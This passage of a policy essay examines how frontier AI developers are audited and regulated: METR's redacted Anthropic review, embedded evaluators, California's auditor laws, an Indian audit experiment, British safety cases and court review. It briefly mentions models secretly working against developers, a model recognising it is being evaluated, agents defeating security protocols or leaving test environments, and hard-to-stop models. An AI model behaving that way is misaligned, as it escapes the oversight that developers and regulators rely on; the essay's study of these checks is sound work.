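But outsiders can't tell who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

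His argument is reasonable, but it leaves the public relying on METR's assertion instead of Anthropic's. METR's is more credible because METR doesn't sell the model. A regulator would have to see the evidence METR saw to check it.

### Levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to help readers of an audit tell a review of a single document from an investigation that lasted months. The levels rise as the auditor gets deeper access and takes less on trust. At the first level, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and still relies on some of what the company tells it. At the fourth, it verifies claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive it. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier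 AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

METR's 2025 review was near the bottom by this measure because it relied on Anthropic's checklist answers and could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the model. Labeling the review accordingly would have helped readers judge how far to trust its facts.

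The levels grade confidence in what the company says and does, rather than confidence that the risk is low. An auditor at the fourth level could be certain that a developer had hidden nothing and still have no good way to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the evidence. The levels therefore help most with checking procedure and repeating tests, and they support a conclusion about risk only by making its premises more reliable.

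### What became of the embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On September 29, the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House in which they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. NPR describes these steps as voluntary and notes that evaluators still have no uniform rules.

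Anthropic has since agreed to give six METR employees access similar to its own risk assessment team's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff may share nearly everything with them except user data, legal matters and the architecture of its models. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes and may request redactions only in categories set in advance. These terms are a clear improvement on those of the earlier reviews.

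Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

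OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research will have a team of six there for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of some of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

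OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. This is a serious gap because California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says standards for this kind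 of work are still unsettled.

Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties.

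### California's registered and credentialed auditors

The two laws that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 regulate the auditors. Under AB 1405, the compulsory one, anyone in California must register with the state's Government Operations Agency before selling or conducting an audit of an AI company's compliance controls, starting January 1, 2029. To register, a firm must list its services, certifications and procedures, but it doesn't have to pass a test of competence.

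AB 1405 also bars an auditor from taking a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. The auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. It must report the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

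SB 813 creates the voluntary tier, made up of independent verification organizations. To get the state's credential, an auditor must show expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. A credentialed auditor must report each year on its standards, governance and any funding that bears on its independence.

Liability gives developers an incentive to get such an audit. If someone sues a company over harm caused by an AI model, SB 813 makes the company's audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the phrase unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That would be fair if the audit examined whatever went wrong. Otherwise a developer could use a favorable report on its record-keeping to defend itself over a model that nobody outside the company had examined, much as the employers in Edelman's research benefited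 from having complaint procedures.

On September 18 Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish its criteria for credentials by May 1, 2027. Mondaq gives two opening dates for the registry, May 1 and December 1, 2027.

AB 1405's independence rule might well exclude Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because the two companies have a joint business group. But the rule covers only compliance audits, so it probably wouldn't apply to much of what embedded evaluators do.

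### Who chooses and pays the assessor

An assessor can have a reason to please a developer without taking its money. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but developers give it free access to their models, which it needs to do the work. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reports. METR has also acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that keeping good relations with companies shaped its process and some of its judgments. It deserves credit for admitting this, since readers have to rely on its judgments when the evidence is secret.

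The best evidence on what such pressure does, and how to remove it, comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years.

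The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of the factories, about a fifth, and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

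Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had passed 93% of factories when only 41% were within the limit. Even if they never failed a clean factory, one with a pass had just a 44% chance of being within the limit, compared with 41% for all factories, so the regulator learned almost nothing from the audit.

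Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. The factories then cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

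### What carries over from Gujarat

A government could assign assessors to AI developers at random and pay the assessors from a fund that developers finance. Both changes would reduce the pressure Saurous described, whether the assessor was checking procedure, repeating tests or judging a conclusion. Newsom's expert panel has suggested that the state consider assigning assessors.

Re-measurement can only partly be applied to AI safety. A second assessor can read the same records to check the first assessor's finding that the developer followed its framework. It can also rerun a fifth of the tests, and the government can pay the first assessor more if the scores agree. But when an assessor says that a model's risk is acceptable, nobody has a measurement of the risk to check this against. A second assessor can only give another opinion. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but they could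 also agree because both made the same mistake.

This limits how far the trial's results apply to AI. Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so their results don't show how well the first two would have worked without the third. A fixed fee removes an auditor's reason to make a factory look good, but it pays the same for a careless visit as for a thorough one. Auditors in Gujarat had a reason to be thorough because they knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

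Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of assessors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. If only four or five organizations can assess a frontier model, each will repeatedly assess the same few developers and will still want access to those developers for its other research.

A government could partly make up for the lack of a risk measurement by testing the assessors. It could insert a flaw into an old safety case, such as a miscounted survey or a test that the model had probably recognized, and send it out for review along with genuine ones. An assessor that approved the altered case would lose work. This would catch reviewers who are careless or approve everything, a possibility that three instances of agreement between METR and Anthropic could not rule out. The method would work only for reviews done from documents, since an assessor with staff inside the company would notice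 that the case was old, and it would test only for flaws that the government had already thought of.

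## Can a regulator judge a risk it cannot measure?

An outside assessor can say that a safety argument is bad, but only a regulator can keep the product off the market because of it. British regulators have had that power over oil platforms and nuclear plants for decades, and they use it without a measured probability of disaster.

### How British regulators decide

In July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, for acceptance. HSE calls this his central recommendation. The requirement became law in 1992, and an installation cannot operate until HSE has accepted its safety case.

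HSE's 2006 *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* gives assessors 36 principles. An operator has to show that its management system is adequate, that it has arranged for audits, and that it has identified and taken measures to control every hazard that could cause a major accident. It also has to consider further ways to reduce the risk and say which are reasonably practicable.

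"Reasonably practicable" is the main test in British safety law, and regulators usually describe the duty as keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

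ALARP is an outcome-based duty without a numerical limit on risk. It can work when the risk is very uncertain because it concerns particular precautions, and a regulator and a developer who disagree widely about the risk can still agree that a precaution is required. The $9 million safeguard in the earlier example saved society an average of $500 million a year. If the true chance of catastrophe were 50 times lower, it would still save $10 million, more than it cost. If the regulator considered a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeded ten times the benefit, the developer would have to adopt the safeguard even if the chance were 500 times lower.

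Often nobody does this calculation. Inspectors start from good practice, so an operator must justify leaving out a fire wall that others install. Frontier AI has little settled good practice, though a regulator could start with the most careful developer's practices.

ALARP doesn't determine whether the risk left after every practicable precaution is too high to allow. British regulators use numbers to guide that judgment. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE suggested that a worker should face at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of dying from the work, and a member of the public at most 1 in 10,000. For nuclear accidents that kill 100 people or more, inspectors have used an upper level of 1 in 100,000 per year for a site and an objective of 1 in 10 million.

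These limits are not strict. According to *The new safety assessment principles*, a note by the consultancy Risktec on the 2006 nuclear rules, inspectors renamed the "Basic Safety Limit" the "Basic Safety Level" and let plants exceed it if they had an extremely robust ALARP argument. Offshore, the 2005 regulations dropped the specific requirement for quantitative risk assessment. HSE said this did not lower the standard, and put more weight on judging what kind of assessment a hazard needs. Strict legal limits remain for radiation doses, which instruments can measure.

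In nuclear power, the license requires an "adequate" safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), asks inspectors to judge whether the case shows that the operator can meet the law. Where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, inspectors may concentrate mainly on how bad an accident would be and what would stop it, and give less weight to estimates of how likely it is. This seems the right approach for AI too, at least until estimates of likelihood improve.

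Under these principles, a regulator can refuse a case if the operator missed a foreseeable kind of major accident, ignored the uncertainty in its risk assessment, or put an essential part of the argument in another document and only referred to it. HSE also says that a management system is unlikely to look adequate if the case omits basics such as investigating incidents and controlling changes. ONR gives its inspectors a list of common problems with safety cases, along with the failings of the Nimrod case. An inspector can establish any of these defects by reading, asking questions and checking the plant.

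A regulator's acceptance of a safety case certifies less than people may assume. HSE says it decides "if a case for safety has been made", which is a judgment about the operator's argument and arrangements. ONR's draft says a safety case does not by itself make a plant safe, because the operator still has to do what the case says. It also says the operator cannot delegate its responsibility. Acceptance can also go out of date. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* says offshore operators must review a case thoroughly at least every five years, which would be far too seldom for an AI model that its developer revises every few weeks.

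### Leveson's criticism and the accident record

As noted in the discussion of the Nimrod, Leveson thinks safety cases encourage people to look for evidence of safety. She thinks analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she also complains that supporters had written a great deal about how to prepare safety cases but very little that tested whether they prevent accidents.

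She has praised a different model, the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which the Navy set up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat since 1915. It has lost one since the program began, the *Scorpion*, which the program had not certified. SUBSAFE accepts only "objective quality evidence", meaning facts verifiable by observation, measurement or test, so it does not use probabilistic risk estimates.

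SUBSAFE succeeded partly because it aims only to keep water out of the hull and to let the submarine surface if water gets in. A regulator could copy it for an equally specific AI hazard, such as agents leaving a test environment, but it would be much harder to copy for "catastrophic risk". Leveson's demand for a search for evidence that the system is unsafe is easier to meet, because a regulator can do that search before it accepts a safety case.

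The evidence that the British regime reduced accidents is suggestive but weak. Taf Powell, then head of HSE's offshore division, wrote in 2006 that incidents had fallen and that he believed the 1992 regulations had played a significant part. But he was judging his own regime, and equipment and other rules had changed over the same years. No fire or explosion on a British installation since 1988 has killed people on the scale of Piper Alpha. But if the old rules would have led to one such disaster every 25 years on average, keeping them would still have given about a one in four chance of none between 1992 and 2026.

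### Defeating a claim about pathogens

Suppose a developer's safety case claims that its model "cannot give meaningful help" to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Researchers call this an inability argument. The developer's evidence is that the model scored 30% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which expert virologists average 45%, and that none of ten beginners completed a set of harmless laboratory tasks with its help. These figures are invented. An assessor could defeat the argument in several ways without estimating the chance of an epidemic:

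- Weak elicitation: the developer gave the model one attempt per question and no search tool. The assessor allows ten attempts and a literature search, and the score rises to 55%.
- Refusals: the model declined a third of the questions, and the developer marked them as wrong. A version without the safety training answers most of them.
- A missing scenario: the case considers only a beginner working alone. It leaves out a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill, and a user who combines the model with specialized design software.
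- Stale evidence: the developer ran the tests in March, trained the model further, and released it in June with a new ability to interpret photographs of experiments.
- The wrong test: the questions cover troubleshooting, but the claim also covers planning the work.
- Too small a trial: if none of ten beginners succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence.
- Signs of recognition: in some transcripts, the model remarks that the questions look like an evaluation.
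- An undefined term: the developer never says how much help is "meaningful", so no test result could contradict the claim.

The developer can also see from each defect what to repair. It can rerun the tests on the released version, or drop the inability argument and rely on safeguards.

A successful objection shows that the developer has not supported its claim, but not that the model is dangerous. A case that survives every objection has been tested only against those that somebody thought of. A regulator therefore has better grounds for refusing a case than for accepting one. Step 4 of the critics' argument is wrong about refusals and closer to right about acceptances, although an accepted case has at least withstood serious attempts to refute it.

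An assessor can say of any model that it may be hiding an ability or that some scenario is missing. If such doubts were enough to refuse approval, the regulator would refuse everyone, which would amount to a ban. The regulator therefore needs a rule about which doubts count. One reasonable rule would require the assessor to point to specific evidence, such as the transcripts above, and the developer to show that it looked for the general problems with the best available methods.

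### Saying how confident to be

Most safety cases end in a yes-or-no claim, but an assessor may be only partly confident in that claim when some doubts remain unanswered. In 2012, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute proposed measuring this confidence by counting the doubts. If assessors have identified nine and the developer has answered six, confidence is six out of nine. The count is easy to check but gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one.

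In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0 to lay out an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. The method records the evidence for each claim and the reasons that might defeat it. They then tried to assign probabilities to the argument's lowest-level claims. To make this repeatable, they had a language model play a panel of experts, who gave estimates with reasons and revised them after reading one another's.

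They found it difficult to put a number on confidence, but trying to do so improved the safety case. They also propose a way to rank the doubts so that a developer investigates the most important ones first. A simulated panel makes the procedure easier for others to repeat, but it doesn't show that the answers are right. SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes differed widely from human ones.

Even good probabilities for the separate claims would be hard to combine. Suppose a case needs 20 claims to be true and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the same flaw would undermine all of them, the chance could be as high as 95%. If no two of the claims can be false together, it could be zero.

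In 2017, Graydon and Holloway, engineers at NASA, examined a dozen published methods for calculating confidence and found that each could give implausible results, sometimes because strong evidence for one claim hid a lack of evidence for another. Feakins and colleagues have since criticized AI researchers for writing safety cases without learning enough from the engineers who have used them for decades. For now, a regulator would learn more from a list of unanswered doubts, with the evidence that would settle each, than from a confidence percentage.

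### What a court would ask

A developer whose model a regulator refuses will probably sue. American courts have dealt with unmeasured risks in two rather different ways.

In the Benzene case of 1980, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that cut the limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukemia, from ten parts per million to one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had not found that workers faced a significant risk at the old limit. Four justices, in the main opinion, said the agency had to show that such a risk was more likely than not. They said a one in a billion chance of death was clearly not significant and one in a thousand might well be. They also said the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket" and the agency could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

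An AI regulator under a similar statute would have to prove a significant risk before it could set a standard, so it would again have to argue about forecasts. But the Benzene decision interpreted only one statute, and a legislature can instead put the burden of proof on the developer, as American drug law does with manufacturers.

Three years later, in *Baltimore Gas*, the Court was much more deferential. The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radioactivity, although nobody had built a permanent store. The justices unanimously upheld the assumption, saying that courts must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". It helped that the commission had discussed the uncertainty openly and used the assumption for a limited purpose.

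This deference protects a regulator's judgment whether it is cautious or optimistic. In *Baltimore Gas*, it protected an optimistic assumption against a challenge from environmentalists. But it has limits. In *State Farm*, also decided in 1983, the Court rejected the government's decision to drop a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags because officials had not adequately explained why they did not simply require airbags.

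For 40 years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges must decide for themselves what the law means. They still defer to agencies on facts, and the Supreme Court recognized that a legislature can leave a matter to an agency with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". If a federal AI law banned "unacceptable" risk, a judge would first decide how much discretion the word gives the regulator, then whether the regulator had used it reasonably. A legislature that wants the regulator to judge whether a safety case is adequate should therefore say so in the text. *Loper Bright* does not govern how state courts review state agencies. California's courts already interpret statutes independently, giving an agency's view more or less weight depending on the context.

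EU courts apply a similar restraint to complex technical judgments. They ask whether the institution made a "manifest error" or misused or exceeded its powers. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that judges must still check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and that it can support the conclusion.

In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the lower EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, which officials feared would make human infections harder to treat. The EU's scientific committee had not thought the evidence justified a ban. The court held that EU institutions could not act on a purely hypothetical risk but did not have to wait for proof of harm. They could depart from the committee's opinion if they gave scientific reasons of comparable weight.

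An EU court would therefore be unlikely to choose between 30% and 50% in the dispute over the hacking threshold. It would check whether the AI Office had tested the model competently, considered the developer's evidence and explained its conclusion. Judges can change the amount of a fine, however, because the AI Act gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines.

### Objections to discretion, and Carpenter's work on approval

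The first worry is that discretion is arbitrary, and two inspectors might reach opposite decisions on the same case. Published principles and written reasons reduce this problem, and a regulator could measure the remaining inconsistency by giving the same case to two teams. Appeals also help, but they mostly correct unfair refusals, which developers will challenge. Hardly anyone else is in a position to challenge a lenient acceptance, since the safety case is usually confidential. Publishing a summary of each accepted case and letting outside groups contest the decision would partly fix this.

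Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, gives the most developed account of how a regulator uses a veto, based on his study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the FDA's system, which he calls approval regulation, a company must run experiments and then get a license before it can sell its product. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the veto let the FDA shape the evidence itself, because companies could not sell without running the kinds of trials the agency wanted to see.

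The best-known refusal involved a risk that nobody had measured. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, which was already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, later including evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In late 1961 doctors linked it to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children in other countries. Kelsey had withheld approval without estimating the probability of birth defects, because the company's evidence did not support its claim that the drug was safe.

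One famous success is weak evidence of the average quality of such decisions, and regulators have a reason to be too cautious. The public will blame an official who approves a product that causes a disaster but will seldom hear about a useful product that an official delayed.

Another objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Large drug companies have tended to get faster approvals, but this does not prove capture. Carpenter showed in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that an honest regulator protecting its reputation can produce the same pattern, because it knows the established companies better. The same pattern in AI regulation would still favor the few companies that already lead.

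Political pressure often takes the form of a deadline. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied FDA drug approvals after a 1992 law set target dates for reviews. Approvals bunched in the last two months before the deadline, and the drugs approved then were more likely to need serious safety warnings or to leave the market for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data. A regulator of frontier AI would probably face more pressure, since a delay of a few months can use up much of a model's useful life.

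Hiring experts is probably the hardest problem. If the developer bears the burden of proof, the regulator doesn't have to build the case itself, but it still needs people who can find flaws in it, and AI companies pay such people very well. Charging developers for reviews, as British regulators charge operators, would help pay for them.

Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined whether approval regulation would suit frontier AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They doubt that simply copying drug approval would work. A drug is a fixed product, whereas a model changes and other companies build on it. AI's harms are also more uncertain and can spread to people who never used the model. Carpenter and Ezell advise learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests first. This is a good argument against relying on approval alone, but a weaker one against giving a regulator any veto, since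 the reviewer in the pathogen example needed only ordinary skepticism and access to the model.

### California's proposal

In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger AI rules. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and agents that defeated security protocols. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that some of the measures he asked about, including a "kill switch", were in the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

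The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for regulatory markets. Its most important recommendation, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is for the state to set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to the companies. That would fill the main gap in SB 53, which gives nobody a way to object that a developer promised too little.

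Licensed assessors would turn the standards into tests and examine models throughout training, development and use. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites Anadolu Agency, the assessors would give state regulators unredacted findings, so officials would see the kind of evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's published assessment. The state could revoke an assessor's license and, CalMatters reports, would consider assigning assessors to companies itself. Developers would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, down from 15 days.

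The emergency shutdown power would let officials order a developer to stop a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order when the danger has passed. Saxena adds in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the power would apply when the developer cannot or will not contain the system.

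This test does not require a probability estimate, but the state would have to supply the evidence. An offshore operator in Britain cannot start work until HSE is satisfied, whereas a Californian official who only found a developer's safety argument weak would not have compelling evidence of an imminent threat. The official would have to rely on the new standards. The order might also come too late. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the state's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable.

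The state would also get a reserve power to cap the use of AI to develop more advanced AI. The report does not recommend using it immediately, but *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety* calls for the cap to start now, arguing that it may be too late once the danger is clear.

Some of the industry accepts a veto in principle. On November 30 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block models it considers unsafe after independent testing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, but someone would still have to judge which systems those are.

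None of California's recommendations is law yet. On November 23 Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. On December 1 he said four lawmakers had drafted bills, and he would issue an order the following week so agencies could start preparing for them. He did not name the lawmakers, but CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) mentions proposals from two state senators, Josh Becker and Jerry McNerney. Becker's bill would pace AI development, and McNerney wants state standards and mandatory evaluations.

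The timetable looks unrealistic. Chris Micheli, an expert on the state's legislature, says in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) that the old session ended on November 30 and every pending bill died with it. The new Legislature meets for about two hours on December 7 and then breaks until January 4, the day Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom. Becerra has called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification and shutdown authority. He would probably decide whether to call a special session, in which a bill could take effect immediately.
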